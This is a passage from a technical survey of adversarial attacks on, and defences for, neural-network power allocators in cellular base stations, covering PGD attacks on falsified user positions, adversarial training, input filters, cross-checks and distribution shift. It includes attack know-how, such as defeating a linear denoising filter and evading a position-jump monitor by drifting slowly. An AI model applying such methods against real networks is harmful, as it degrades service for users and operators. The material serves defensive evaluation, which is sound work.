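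The test was also mild, since a 10% change in link gain is about 0.4 dB, compared with the 8 dB that Tuna and colleagues allowed. The attack made the network's original decision less likely, but this may barely lower the reward, because the next most likely decision may be almost as good. Zheng and colleagues say they did not model adaptive attackers, and they cite earlier work in which PGD sharply reduced the performance of several reinforcement learning algorithms, including the type they used. Their result supports robustness to 10% errors in link gain but doesn't establish that the design resists larger or better-aimed attacks. Zheng and colleagues also cite two 2025 papers in which Ergu's team extended its work to communication between vehicles.

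Graph neural networks can also be attacked through the structure of the graph. An evaluator can perturb the channel gains on the edges with the same gradient methods, but an attacker might also add a fake user, which adds a node and several edges. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks based Spatial Resource Management* (2023), which concerns devices that communicate directly with each other, points out that graph structure is discrete and therefore harder to attack than images. A gradient gives the effect of a slightly larger gain but not of an extra user, so an evaluator has to try such changes one by one, for example by placing a fake user at each point of a grid.

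### The order of a sound test

For a network such as M1 or M2, the weaknesses of these studies suggest the following order.

1. Assemble the system as it will run, including any rescaling or other correction of the outputs. Testing the bare network measures failures that the correction would remove and can miss those that remain.

2. Draw test layouts at random and keep all of them. Record how often the uncorrected outputs exceed the budget, by how many milliwatts, and what rate each user gets compared with the solver's allocation.

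3. Decide which inputs an attacker could change and by how much. For a falsified phone this means two coordinates and shifts from centimetres to hundreds of metres. For a malicious application with write access it means all 40 coordinates, with the same false values going to all four networks.

4. Apply random shifts of the same size as the planned attacks, and separately apply errors typical of the positioning system. If ordinary errors already cause failures, the network needs fixing whether or not anybody attacks it.

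5. Attack the user rates after correction. With $r$ for the rescaling step, $f$ for the four networks together and $\gamma_{jk}(\mathbf p\mid\mathbf x)$ for the SINR that powers $\mathbf p$ produce when the users are really at $\mathbf x$, the search is

$$\min_{\lVert\boldsymbol\eta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \sum_{j,k}\log\gamma_{jk}\Big(r\big(f(\mathbf x+\boldsymbol\eta)\big)\,\Big|\,\mathbf x\Big).$$

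The rescaling step and the SINR formula are both differentiable almost everywhere, so PGD can use gradients computed through the whole chain. A second run should target the lowest user rate.

6. Adapt the attack to every other defence in the system. If a monitor rejects sudden jumps in position, restrict the search to shifts that the monitor would accept. Clipping and rounding make the gradient zero over wide ranges, so PGD may stop early and make a weak system look strong. In that case, replace the step with a smooth approximation during the search, or use a search that needs no gradient, and always score the result on the real system.

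7. Check that the attack works. PGD should do at least as much damage as FGSM and random shifts, more steps and more random starts should not change the result much, and damage should grow with $\epsilon$. Keep increasing $\epsilon$ until performance collapses. If it never does, even with positions that are completely wrong, the search is probably faulty.

8. Give the solver the same false inputs, to separate network loss from input loss.

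9. Repeat the attack with surrogates and universal perturbations. Train the surrogate on data that an outsider could obtain, and choose the perturbation on different layouts from those used for the final score.

10. Repeat everything on several copies of the network, trained from different random starting weights, and report the range. For each layout, also record the smallest shift that causes a chosen loss, such as 10% of any user's rate. The distribution of those shifts is more informative than a success rate at one value of $\epsilon$, and an operator can compare it directly with the accuracy of the positioning system.

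## Hardening the network against altered inputs

Rescaling keeps a base station within its power budget however an attacker alters the input, but it does not restore a good split of power between users. To protect the split, an operator can train the network to be less sensitive to altered inputs, clean the inputs, or stop false inputs from reaching the network.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

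Adversarial training exposes the network to attacks while it is still learning. In its standard form it solves

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ \max_{\lVert\boldsymbol\eta_n\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(\mathbf x_n+\boldsymbol\eta_n),\,\boldsymbol\rho_n\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the training error and $\boldsymbol\rho_n$ holds the solver's powers for the true layout. The inner maximisation finds the worst shift for each layout under the current weights $\theta$, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce the error at that shift. Training alternates between the two. It attacks a batch of layouts, updates the weights once, and attacks the next batch with the new weights. With 40-step PGD, each update takes about 40 times as much computation as in ordinary training, which is affordable for networks as small as M1 and M2.

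The labels stay the same because the users have not moved. If the shifts are as large as 100 m, however, the network cannot infer a user's true position from the false one, so it can at best learn a compromise between all the possible true positions. A larger $\epsilon$ therefore protects against larger shifts but reduces accuracy on unaltered reports.

Manoj and colleagues used a simpler procedure.

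1. Train a standard network on the true positions.
2. Run PGD once against that network, for every training layout and every cell.
3. Train a new network on the shifted positions, with the solver's original powers as labels.
4. Stop when the error on shifted validation layouts no longer falls, since overfitting makes an adversarially trained network less robust.

This shortcut leaves out the repetition, so the new network trains on the shifts from step 2, which are worst for the old network, and never on the shifts that are worst for itself. PGD also has a different objective from training. It looks for shifts that raise the total power, while training reduces the error in the individual powers. A shift that makes the individual powers badly wrong but leaves the total unchanged is therefore unlikely to appear in the training data.

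For a system that rescales its outputs, a builder could use the users' rates in both halves:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ \max_{\lVert\boldsymbol\eta_n\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \Big[-\sum_{j,k}\log\gamma_{jk}\Big(r\big(f_\theta(\mathbf x_n+\boldsymbol\eta_n)\big)\,\Big|\,\mathbf x_n\Big)\Big],$$

with $r$ for the rescaling step. This is the unsupervised objective with an attack inside it.

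Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the alternating form on a related problem in *Adversarial Pilot Injection Against AI-Based CSI Feedback in FDD Massive MIMO Systems*. Phones estimate their channel from the base station's pilots, compress the estimate with a neural network and send it back, while the attacker transmits during the pilots. Zhai and colleagues trained the attack and the defended network in turn, then optimised new attacks against the finished network. The error in the base station's reconstructed channel was 2.40 to 3.79 dB lower than without the defence, a reduction of about 42% to 58%.

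The defense still leaves a large error. In one setting, the attack raised the undefended system's error to 0.84 dB, so the error had more energy than the channel itself. Gaussian interference raised it only to −10.31 dB. Reducing the attack's error by 3.79 dB would leave it with about half the channel's energy.

### What the shortcut achieved on M1 and M2

Manoj and colleagues attacked the retrained networks with the same methods as before. The table gives the share of outputs that exceeded the budget.

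| Network | Precoder | Shift per coordinate | PGD, standard training | FGSM, adversarial training | PGD and MI-FGSM, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | M-MMSE | 0.2 m | 58% | at most 13% | at most 13% |
| M2 | M-MMSE | 0.2 m | 91% | 8% | 20–25% |
| M1 | MR | 0.3 m | 48% | under 1.5% | under 1.5% |
| M2 | MR | 0.3 m | 96% | 3.7% | 12–18% |

The rates were lower still for smaller shifts. At 0.1 m with M-MMSE precoding, every attack succeeded on less than 3% of outputs for both networks. Random shifts no longer made any network exceed its budget. The paper does not give the size of the shifts in the training data, so anyone repeating the experiment has to choose it.

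Part of the improvement may come from a safety margin rather than lower sensitivity. Suppose an attack raises the standard network's total power from 495 to 503 mW. Retraining teaches the new network to return 495 mW at the shifted positions, so it may return about 487 mW at the unshifted ones. The same attack then raises the total only to 495 mW, which is within the budget, even though the network is as sensitive as before. The absence of violations under random shifts fits this explanation. It could be tested by scaling down the standard network's outputs until its average total matches the retrained network's, then attacking both.

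### Rates after retraining and rescaling

User rates are better evidence, because a safety margin of a few milliwatts barely affects them. In Manoj and colleagues' rate test on M1, the attack lowered rates by about 5 bit/s/Hz at the median. Rescaling alone recovered part of that loss. Adversarial training and rescaling together reduced the loss to about 1 bit/s/Hz, and the team saw no loss on unaltered inputs.

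Two features of this test favour the defence. The results with the defence cover only FGSM, although PGD did slightly more damage to the undefended network. The attack also lowers total power, the one quantity that rescaling restores. An attacker who knows about the rescaling would target the split of power between users instead, and the loss could then exceed 1 bit/s/Hz.

Their rescaling formula also uses information that a base station would not have. It sets

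$$\hat\rho^{\,\mathrm R}_{jk}=\hat\rho^{\,\mathrm{adv}}_{jk}\ \frac{\sum_{i}\rho_{ji}}{\sum_{i}\hat\rho^{\,\mathrm{adv}}_{ji}},$$

where the sum in the numerator is the solver's total for the true layout. Computing that total requires the solver that the network replaces. A deployed system would put the 500 mW budget there, which gives too much power to any cell where the solver uses less. The difference may be small on this dataset, since Sahay and colleagues describe the solver's total as always equal to the budget. The max-product problem itself guarantees this for only one cell.

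### Filtering the inputs with a denoising autoencoder

Sahay and colleagues put a denoising autoencoder in front of the power allocation network instead of replacing the network, as adversarial training does. The autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs a cleaned version. It reduces the 40 coordinates to 32 and then 16 numbers, and expands them back to 32 and then 40. Each base station has its own autoencoder. The training data contain every layout twice, once unaltered and once after a PGD attack on the power allocation network, and the target is the true layout in both cases.

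Sahay and colleagues tested the filter against much larger shifts than Manoj and colleagues did. They altered normalised coordinates, in which one unit is about 145 m. Their PGD takes ten steps, so with a step of 0.05 a user can appear up to 103 m from their true position. On M2 with M-MMSE precoding, this attack made 99.27% of outputs exceed the budget without the filter and 24.01% with it. With steps twice as long and MR precoding, the filter cut the share of such outputs from nearly 100% to about 10%, both on M2 and on their own "Model 1".

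They compared the filter with adversarial training and with defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the first network's outputs. With MR precoding and the longest steps, both alternatives failed on nearly 100% of layouts. When the attacker computed the shifts on Model 1 and applied them to Model 2, violations reached about 70% with no defence, 82% with distillation, 58% with adversarial training and 11% with the filter. But in some tests with M-MMSE precoding, the filter slightly increased the success of transferred FGSM attacks.

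These results do not contradict those of Manoj and colleagues, because a network trained to withstand small shifts would not be expected to withstand shifts of 100 m or more. The units also need checking, since Manoj and colleagues give their shifts in metres and do not mention normalisation. If they too had altered normalised coordinates, their shift of 0.2 would be 29 m per coordinate instead of 20 cm. The survey *Secure Communications, Sensing, and Computing Towards Next-Generation Networks* (2026) calls for shared evaluation frameworks and public datasets for attacks on radio systems, and a common scale for shifts would be a useful start.

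### What the filter costs without an attack

The filter changes honest inputs too. The table gives the share of outputs over the budget when nobody attacks.

| Network | Precoder | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | M-MMSE | 5.31% | 14.57% |
| Model 1 | MR | 4.63% | 0.67% |
| M2 | M-MMSE | 9.15% | 20.64% |
| M2 | MR | 5.97% | 2.69% |

With M-MMSE precoding, the filter more than doubles the violations, which Sahay and colleagues call a slight trade-off. Most of the 24.01% violation rate that remains on M2 under attack would therefore occur even without an attack. Rescaling would remove all these violations with or without the filter, so the filter is worth having only if it improves the users' rates, which Sahay and colleagues did not report.

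The filter can be expected to lower them. Its layers are all linear, and if the positions of the 20 users are independent, as random placement implies, a linear filter that compresses 40 coordinates into 16 numbers can preserve at most 16/40, or 40%, of the variation between layouts. A coordinate inside a 250 m cell has a standard deviation of about 72 m, so the filtered coordinates would typically be wrong by at least 56 m even without an attack. A network that works from such imprecise positions gives similar powers to very different layouts. An attacker would have difficulty pushing this network over the budget, but the network would also serve users badly, and a count of violations does not measure how well users are served.

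### When the attacker knows about the filter

Sahay and colleagues assume that the attacker may know the network's weights but never knows about the filter. They exclude a fully informed attacker as impractical because outsiders rarely know every processing step inside a base station. They argue that an attacker could know the network alone if the operator uses a publicly available one. But an allocator is trained for one cell at one site, so an operator is unlikely to download it ready-made. Someone who copies the weights from a base station or a supplier would probably find the filter stored with them. Sahay and colleagues have also published their code, so an outsider with similar data could train a similar filter.

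Knowing the filter would make the attack easy. If the filter computes $\mathbf W\mathbf x+\mathbf d$ and the network's first layer multiplies its input by $\mathbf A$ and adds $\mathbf c$, the two together compute

$$\mathbf A(\mathbf W\mathbf x+\mathbf d)+\mathbf c=(\mathbf A\mathbf W)\,\mathbf x+(\mathbf A\mathbf d+\mathbf c),$$

which is just another first layer. M2 with its filter is therefore an ordinary network of the same shape as M2 with different weights, and the attacks in the paper are transfer attacks on it. Merging the two would save the 0.87 ms that the filter adds to a 1.25 ms pass. It would also let an evaluator run PGD on the complete system without any special technique.

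Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, put three published denoising filters in front of an image classifier that had already gone through adversarial training. Under a PGD attack by someone who knew the whole system, the classifier alone was right on 43.29% of images. Adding a filter lowered this to 27.35%, 13.71% or 7.86%, depending on the filter. In their example, the attacked images were on average about 2.5 times as far from the originals after filtering as before. Training a filter on attacks against the complete system restored accuracy to 41.65%, about the same as with no filter.

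Later filters show the same pattern. *FlowPure* (2025) reports that its filter is substantially robust against attackers who do not know about it, but that every filter tested, including its own, collapses against fully informed attackers. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which studies AI agents that read images of web-shop pages, reports that accuracy with a compression filter fell from 40.0% to 8.3% once the attack took the filter into account. In *Combatting Adversarial Attacks through Denoising and Dimensionality Reduction* (2018), an early version of the denoising autoencoder for images raised average accuracy from 13.76% to 95.55%, but against an attacker who did not know about the filter.

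Images and positions are different kinds of input, so the percentages for images can't be assumed to hold for positions. The mechanism still applies, because PGD needs only a gradient through the complete system, and the gradient through a linear filter can be computed exactly.

Rounding the coordinates does not, on average, reduce the effect of small shifts. With a 5 m grid, a 20 cm shift changes the rounded value of only 4% of coordinates, but it changes each of those by 5 m. The average change per coordinate is still 20 cm, so if the network responds almost linearly, total power rises by the same amount on average as it would without rounding.

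### Smaller networks, ensembles and switching

M1 remained less vulnerable than M2 after adversarial training. Choosing M1 means accepting some loss of accuracy, but it requires no extra computation. Budget violations alone cannot show that M1 is less sensitive, so an operator should compare the two models' user rates after rescaling before treating M1's smaller size as a defence.

An ensemble runs several networks and averages the powers they allocate. If each allocation is feasible, the average is too. An ensemble helps against input shifts that harm one network but not the others. For example, shifts computed on M2 rarely worked on M1. With MR precoding, however, shifts computed on M1 transferred much better to M2, so networks trained on the same data can share weaknesses. An attacker who has all the weights can attack the ensemble by following the gradient of the average.

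Moving-target defence switches between networks at unpredictable times so that the attacker doesn't know which one is running. *Towards Secure Intelligent O-RAN Architecture* (2024) tested it on a network that learned by trial and error to admit service requests and assign resources to them. An attack reduced the admission rate by 91% without the defence and by 21.5% with it. The test assumed that the attacker affects only one of the available models, during training. The smaller loss could come simply from running the affected model less often, since a 91% loss that occurs a quarter of the time averages about 23%. Switching would not reduce the loss from an altered input that works on all the models, and the universal perturbations in the previous section come close to doing so.

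### Smoothness penalties and graph networks

Instead of adding attacked examples, a builder can penalise sensitivity itself, with a term such as

$$\lambda\max_{\lVert\boldsymbol\eta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\big\lVert f_\theta(\mathbf x+\boldsymbol\eta)-f_\theta(\mathbf x)\big\rVert^2$$

in the training loss. The term needs no labels, and it penalises a change in the split as much as a change in the total. It also treats increases and decreases alike, so it should not create the hidden margin that one-sided training examples can. If $\lambda$ is too large, the network gives every layout nearly the same powers.

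*Enhancing O-RAN Security* (2024) applied both approaches to a graph neural network that decides which base station serves each phone. For adversarial training, the researchers ran PGD on the network's inputs and fine-tuned it on the situations that resulted from its altered decisions. This matters for any controller whose decisions affect its next inputs, because a wrong decision can lead to situations that ordinary training never covers. Their second method adds a smoothness term that limits how far a bounded perturbation can change the network's decisions (the section on bounding failures explains what such a guarantee requires).

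Recent proposals mostly concern related tasks, and few include results on power allocation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026), a survey of learned radio controllers, lists adversarial training, smoothness penalties, anomaly detection and moving-target defence as options for the near-real-time controller. *Agentic Graph Neural Networks for Wireless Communications and Networking* (2025), a survey of graph networks, treats resistance to manipulation as a requirement for deployment. Its example for resource management is a 2023 study that proposes attacks and a detector, but no hardened network.

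### Detecting odd inputs

That study, *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks based Spatial Resource Management*, looks for attacks in the eigenvalues of the channels, numbers that summarise how strong the links are and how much they overlap. In the simulation, the eigenvalues followed a Johnson's SU distribution when there was no attack. The attacks noticeably changed the distribution's shape, and the most effective one changed its type. Comparing distributions requires many samples, so this kind of detector is better suited to a sustained attack than to a single false input.

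Positions give a detector less to check. In the running case users appear at random places, so no test on a single layout can tell the original from one with every user shifted by 20 cm. A detector can check whether a position lies inside the cell, whether several users report the same spot, and how far each user has moved since the last report. A sudden jump of 100 m would stand out, and most of the shifts that Sahay and colleagues tested would fail this check. An attacker could still evade it by moving the false position away from the true one at walking pace.

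### Protecting the inputs themselves

Authentication prevents an attacker from altering a report on its way to the network. The phone adds a code computed from the report and a secret key, and the receiver rejects any report whose code does not match. The check has to happen at the network's input. If the base station verifies the code and then stores the position in a shared database, an application with write access can still change the position.

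An authenticated report can still be false. A phone with malicious software signs whatever position the software supplies, and an uncompromised phone signs the wrong position if it has accepted forged satellite signals. Zhai and colleagues make the same point about channel reports, which can arrive without bit errors and still describe a contaminated estimate. Protecting the computer does not help against false measurements either. *Enhancing O-RAN Security* considers confidential computing, in which hardware shields a program and its data from other software, and notes that it cannot stop an attacker who injects noise while phones measure signal power.

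An independent measurement can expose false but authentic reports. Manoj and colleagues suggest that a base station could detect large shifts in reported position by making its own coarse location estimate. It can estimate a user's distance from signal travel time and direction from the phases at its antennas. A signal with 20 MHz of bandwidth can distinguish arrival times about 50 ns apart, equivalent to 15 m of travel, and averaging can refine this. Received power is a weaker check because, with shadowing of 8 dB, as in the simulation by Tuna and colleagues, a user who seems to be 100 m away could easily be anywhere from 61 to 163 m away.

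Attackers can falsify radio measurements too, so the check should draw on several receivers. *Sec5GLoc* (2025) locates devices indoors using a neural network that learns how much weight to give the signal at each of several fixed radio units. When the researchers falsified the signal of the most influential unit, the estimated position moved only part of the way towards the false location. Under the same attack, a version that weighted all units equally had a mean error about 1.38 m larger. That difference would not matter for a check with a tolerance of 15 m.

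An operator could feed the neural network the base stations' own position estimates, or average channel gains, instead of positions reported by phones. The operator would then not have to trust those reports, but attackers could still tamper with the pilots and other radio measurements.

### Matching the defence to the attacker

A cross-check catches shifts larger than its tolerance, perhaps 15 m, and adversarial training should cover the smaller ones. The $\epsilon$ for training should therefore be based on the check's tolerance rather than on the centimetre-scale shifts in the attack papers. The table assumes that the base station rescales its outputs in every case.

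| Attacker | Most useful defence | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider with one fixed set of shifts for all layouts | Adversarial training; keeping the training data private | Shifts larger than those in training |
| Satellite spoofer, or malicious software on a few phones | Cross-check against travel time and direction | Errors within the tolerance of the check |
| Transmitter that disturbs the pilots | Adversarial training on contaminated channel estimates | Loss that a solver would suffer too |
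| Application with access to the shared database | Strict write permissions; authentication checked at the network's input | Applications that have to write this data |
| Insider who knows the weights and every defence | Repeated adversarial training on user rates | Reduced rates for some users |

Adversarial training also covers the universal perturbations of Millán Santos and colleagues, as long as they are no larger than the shifts used in training. A universal perturbation is one of the shifts that PGD searches through for each layout, so if the search works well, it cannot do more harm than the shift PGD finds. Filters and secret switching between networks help only against the outsider. Against an insider who can read the base station's software, access control does more than any training method, because anyone who can read the weights may also be able to replace them.

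## Testing and training for changed radio conditions

A learned allocator can also fail without an attack when conditions at its site come to differ from those in its training data, which researchers call distribution shift. For example, a new building may block the line of sight to some users, a festival may fill a normally empty field, or channel reports may arrive late. A solver with fresh measurements adjusts to most such changes, so the useful measure is how much the network's performance drops relative to the solver's.

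### Which changes the input shows

*Robust Processing and Learning* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) lists uncertainties in wireless systems, including moving scatterers, ageing hardware, base stations installed away from their planned positions, users joining and leaving, and outdated training data. A neural network can respond to one of these changes only if the change is reflected in its input.

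| Change | User positions (M1, M2) | Average channel gains (PowerNet) | Momentary channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users gather in new places | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A building or vehicle blocks a user | No | Yes | Yes |
| A line-of-sight path appears | No | Only as a stronger gain | Yes |
| Neighbouring antennas receive more similar signals | No | No | Yes |
| The noise level rises | No | No | No |
| The input is out of date | No | No | No |

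When a change in radio conditions does not appear in the network's input, the remedy is to add an input, such as a noise measurement or a time stamp. Training helps with changes that appear in the input but were missing from the training data.

Momentary channels go out of date fastest. For a user with scatterers on all sides, a standard model gives the correlation between a channel and the same channel after a delay $\tau$ as

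$$r=J_0\!\left(\frac{2\pi v\tau}{\lambda}\right),$$

where $v$ is the user's speed, $\lambda$ is the wavelength and $J_0$ is a Bessel function. At 3.5 GHz and a delay of 1 ms, $r$ is 0.997 for a pedestrian at 1.5 m/s but only 0.11 for a car at 30 m/s. Average gains change only as users move by metres, which gives M1, M2 and PowerNet much more time.

### More or fewer users

M1 accepts exactly 20 users. Its first layer multiplies their 40 coordinates by a 64 × 40 weight matrix, so adding a 21st user causes an error. Every fully connected network has this limit, and so does a convolutional network that ends in a fully connected layer. Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Neural Networks for Scalable Radio Resource Management*, note that such designs can serve at most as many users as they had in training.

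A network can serve fewer users if its input can mark a user as absent. PowerNet does this by setting the user's channel gains to zero, but Chien and colleagues warn that this method fails for the max-product and max-min objectives. A user with zero gain has zero SINR at any power, so the product and the minimum of all SINRs are zero for every allocation, and neither objective can distinguish good allocations from bad ones. The method works for the sum rate because an absent user adds nothing to the sum. For a max-product network like M1, a builder could instead add one input per user that marks presence, and make the labels by running the solver on the present users only.

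Chien and colleagues trained PowerNet on uplink layouts with four cells and ten possible users per cell. Each user was active with probability 2/3. They then changed one condition at a time. The table compares PowerNet's sum spectral efficiency with that of the iterative algorithm it copies.

| Condition in the test | Share of the algorithm's result |
|---|---|
| As in training | 98.5% |
| Users active with probability 1/3 | Almost 99% |
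| Users active with probability 5/6 | 98.4% |
| A different random probability for each user | 98.7% |
| 100 antennas instead of 200 | 98.7% |
| A different path-loss formula | Over 98% |

None of these changes noticeably reduced performance, but several were milder than they appear. With an activity of 2/3, about 2% of training cells had three or fewer active users. That is about 118,000 cells across the 1.5 million training layouts, so the training data already included many lightly loaded cells. The second path-loss formula raises a user's gain by 4.6 dB at 35 m from the base station and lowers it by 0.7 dB in the corner of the cell. Both changes are smaller than the 7 dB standard deviation of the random shadowing in the training data. Chien and colleagues believe this shadowing explains the result. The tests are therefore better evidence for training on widely varied data than for PowerNet's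 ability to handle unfamiliar conditions.

Graph networks and unfolded algorithms accept any number of users. Shen and colleagues trained a graph network on 50 transmitter-receiver pairs in a square kilometre and tested it on up to 1,000 pairs in a proportionally larger area. The graph network reached 98.1% to 98.9% of WMMSE's weighted sum rate, no worse than at the original size. Distant transmitters cause little interference, so at constant density each pair faces similar interference in a large area and a small one.

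The graph network performed less well at higher densities. With 500 pairs in the original square kilometre, ten times the training density, it reached 94.5% to 95.3%. When each transmitter had two antennas and the network also had to choose the beam directions, it reached about 91%. Shen and colleagues conclude that much higher densities require extra training.

*Unfolding WMMSE using Graph Neural Networks for Efficient Power Allocation* (Chowdhury et al., 2020) shows that a network can accept a changed layout and still handle it poorly. The paper's unfolded network runs four rounds of WMMSE, with small graph networks adjusting the weights $w$ in each round. On the 20-pair layout used for training, it achieved an average sum rate of 83.21, compared with 82.94 for WMMSE with up to 100 rounds and 76.49 for WMMSE stopped after four. When the researchers moved the transmitters closer together,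 the learned adjustments became harmful, and the network performed worse than WMMSE stopped after four rounds.

A second version, trained on a mixture of densities, stayed close to WMMSE throughout. A version trained on 10 to 30 pairs also stayed close, while the version trained only on 20 performed worse with either more or fewer pairs. The researchers tested each mixed-trained version over the same range it was trained on, so the results show that one network can cover a wide range, but not how it performs outside that range. Four rounds of plain WMMSE are a useful benchmark for any unfolded design, because they take almost no computation and need no training data.

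### Training on one kind of fading and testing on others

Liu and Yang made the most direct test of changed fading. They studied hybrid precoding, in which a base station combines adjustable phase shifters at its antennas with a smaller digital precoder. A neural network sets both parts, which together determine the power for each user. The simulated base station has 16 antennas and serves four users, and the objective is to maximize the sum rate while giving each user at least 1 bit/s/Hz. Precoding depends on momentary channels, so a change in fading affects it more directly than it affects power allocation based on averages.

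Researchers trained three neural network designs, each on 100,000 channels with Rayleigh fading, in which a signal arrives over many scattered paths and none dominates. They then tested the networks, without adjustment, on sets of 2,000 channels of other types. Each score is a network's zero-scored average rate divided by that of a conventional solver. The table gives the results for 3D-GNN, a graph network, when channels are correlated either between neighbouring antennas or between users. Standard training means primal-dual training.

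| Correlation | Antennas, standard training | Antennas, Liu and Yang's training | Users, standard training | Users, Liu and Yang's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99.1% | 100.3% | 98.7% | 100.0% |
| 0.4 | 98.5% | 99.9% | 97.3% | 99.4% |
| 0.6 | 96.4% | 99.5% | 93.8% | 98.1% |
| 0.8 | 84.9% | 95.5% | 79.2% | 93.0% |

The fall is slow at first and then steep, so a test that stopped at a correlation of 0.4 would have missed the steep part. Liu and Yang expect high correlation where users stand close together, scatterers are few or antennas are closely spaced.

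The other two designs lost more. A recursive graph network fell to 78.3% at an antenna correlation of 0.8 and to 72.6% at a user correlation of 0.8. The new training method raised its score by 4.1 to 20.3 percentage points at correlations of 0.6 and above. The same method raised the convolutional network's score by 10.2 to 22.6 points across all correlations, which Liu and Yang attribute to less overfitting. Even so, that network reached only 84.0% and 80.2% in the two hardest cases.

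Sparse channels, in which the signal arrives over only a few paths, had a similar effect. The 3D-GNN with standard training fell from 96.4% with five paths to 86.0% with two. Liu and Yang also tested the same network on city channel models from 3GPP, the body that writes mobile network standards. In large cells, it reached 91.5% with a line of sight and 97.0% without one. In small cells, it reached 87.2% with a line of sight but only 76.4% without one. This lowest score came from scattered signals, even though they might seem closest to the training data. A plausible reason is that the 3GPP models give users channels with very different average strengths, whereas in training every user's channel had the same average strength.

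### What the ratios and violation rates hide

Some ratios exceed 100% because the solver is not optimal. It fixes the phase shifters by a simple rule and optimises only the rest. A ratio close to 100% can therefore hide a large loss. For large cells without a line of sight, the recursive network scored 95.0% with standard training, which is only 85% of the 111.3% that the same design scored with the new method.

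On Rician fading channels, where a line-of-sight path carried ten times as much power as the scattered paths, the new method raised the recursive network's average rate, as a percentage of the solver's, by 4.7 percentage points and lowered its violation rate by 4.9 points. On Rayleigh channels, about 0.3% of outputs (six of 2,000 channels) violated a minimum rate with either training method. The solver never violated a minimum rate on either type of channel.

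The two Rician gains probably reflect the same improvement, because the average counts every violation as zero. Removing violations on 4.9% of channels therefore raises the average by nearly that much even if no other rate changes. The 3GPP tests give separate evidence on rates, because Liu and Yang removed the minimum rate requirements there, which were too hard to satisfy. The convolutional network still improved from 69.4% to 77.3% in small cells without a line of sight, and from 74.2% to 82.7% in small cells with one.

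With the new training, both graph networks achieved about 85% of the solver's rate when the line-of-sight path carried 100 times the scattered power. Two adversarial training methods designed for labelled data did little better than standard training, and made the networks slightly worse on channels close to Rayleigh fading.

On the same processor, the recursive network took 15.48 ms and the solver took 5,498 ms, about 355 times as long. Even 15.48 ms may be too long for this task. A user walking at 1.5 m/s moves 2.3 cm in that time, more than two wavelengths at the 28 GHz used in the 3GPP tests. Where scattering dominates, the momentary channel has already changed by then. A graphics processor would shorten the delay. A delay of 15 ms would be short enough for power allocation based on average gains.

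### Why the worst case means the largest regret

Liu and Yang's method looks for channels on which the network does badly and trains it on those. The simplest search would look for the lowest rate, but a low rate can be the channel's fault. The 3GPP results for the 3D-GNN with standard training show the difference:

| Channel | Solver (bit/s/Hz) | Network (bit/s/Hz) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
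| Large cells, no line of sight | 9.74 | 9.45 | 0.29 |
| Small cells, no line of sight | 14.89 | 11.38 | 3.51 |

Regret is the objective value lost by using the network's output instead of the best one. Measured against this solver, regret is largest in the small cells, where training could recover twelve times as much as the 0.29 bit/s/Hz it could recover in the large cells. A search for the lowest rate would pick the large cells, while a search for the largest regret picks the small ones.

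To search for it, let $F(\mathbf x,\mathbf y)$ be the cost of allocation $\mathbf y$ on channel $\mathbf x$, such as the negative sum rate, and let $V(\mathbf x)$ be the lowest cost that meets the constraints $G_i(\mathbf x,\mathbf y)\le0$. The regret of network $f$ is

$$D(\mathbf x)=F\big(\mathbf x,f(\mathbf x)\big)-V(\mathbf x).$$

The search needs the gradient of both terms. The chain rule supplies the first:

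$$\frac{\mathrm dF(\mathbf x,f(\mathbf x))}{\mathrm d\mathbf x}=\frac{\partial F}{\partial\mathbf x}+\frac{\partial F}{\partial\mathbf y}\frac{\partial f}{\partial\mathbf x}.$$

The second looks harder, because $V$ depends on how the best allocation changes with the channel, and no formula for that exists. The envelope theorem avoids the problem. At the best allocation, a small change in $\mathbf y$ has no first-order effect on the cost plus the weighted constraints, since otherwise a better allocation would exist nearby. Only the direct effect of the channel remains:

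$$\frac{\mathrm dV}{\mathrm d\mathbf x}=\frac{\partial F}{\partial\mathbf x}+\sum_i\lambda_i^*\frac{\partial G_i}{\partial\mathbf x},$$

where the derivatives take their values at the best allocation and $\lambda_i^*$ is the optimal multiplier of constraint $i$. The formula needs the best allocation for one channel, but not the rule that produces it for every channel.

Liu and Yang go one step further and use the trained network's output in place of the best allocation, and the multiplier network's output in place of $\lambda_i^*$. The two terms $\partial F/\partial\mathbf x$ then cancel, and the search direction becomes

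$$\mathbf d=\frac{\partial F}{\partial\mathbf y}\frac{\partial f}{\partial\mathbf x}-\sum_i\lambda_i\frac{\partial G_i}{\partial\mathbf x}.$$

A power budget does not depend on the channel, so it drops out of the sum, while a minimum rate stays in.

Training first runs for 50 epochs on the original channels so that the network's outputs are close to the best ones. The algorithm then runs five rounds on each batch. In each round, it moves every channel 5/64 along $\mathbf d$, rescales it to length one and updates both networks on the result. Training takes six times as much computation as before, but running the trained network takes no more. Five steps move a channel by at most about 0.39, whereas two independent Rayleigh channels of length one are about 1.4 apart. The altered channels therefore stay fairly close to the training data, and the method does not guarantee the gains found in experiments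 on very different channels.

Replacing the best allocation with the network's output can mislead the search. Suppose the cost is $(y-x)^2$, for which the best answer is $y=x$, and the network $f$ ignores its input and always returns 3. Its regret is $(3-x)^2$, which grows as $x$ moves away from 3, but $\partial f/\partial x$ is zero, so the shortcut gives the search no direction. The same could happen with any channel feature that a real network has learned to ignore. Where a solver can supply the true best allocation, as it can for the max-product problem, the envelope theorem gives the exact gradient with one solver run per step.

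The method is a practical substitute for distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a network for the worst probability distribution within a set distance of the training distribution. This is usually the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The distributional problem is hard to solve directly because nobody can sample from the worst distribution before finding it. The method instead moves individual training channels, which is easier. Liu and Yang cite proofs for labelled data that the adversarial objective is an upper bound on the distributional one as the number of samples grows.

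### Errors in the channel estimates

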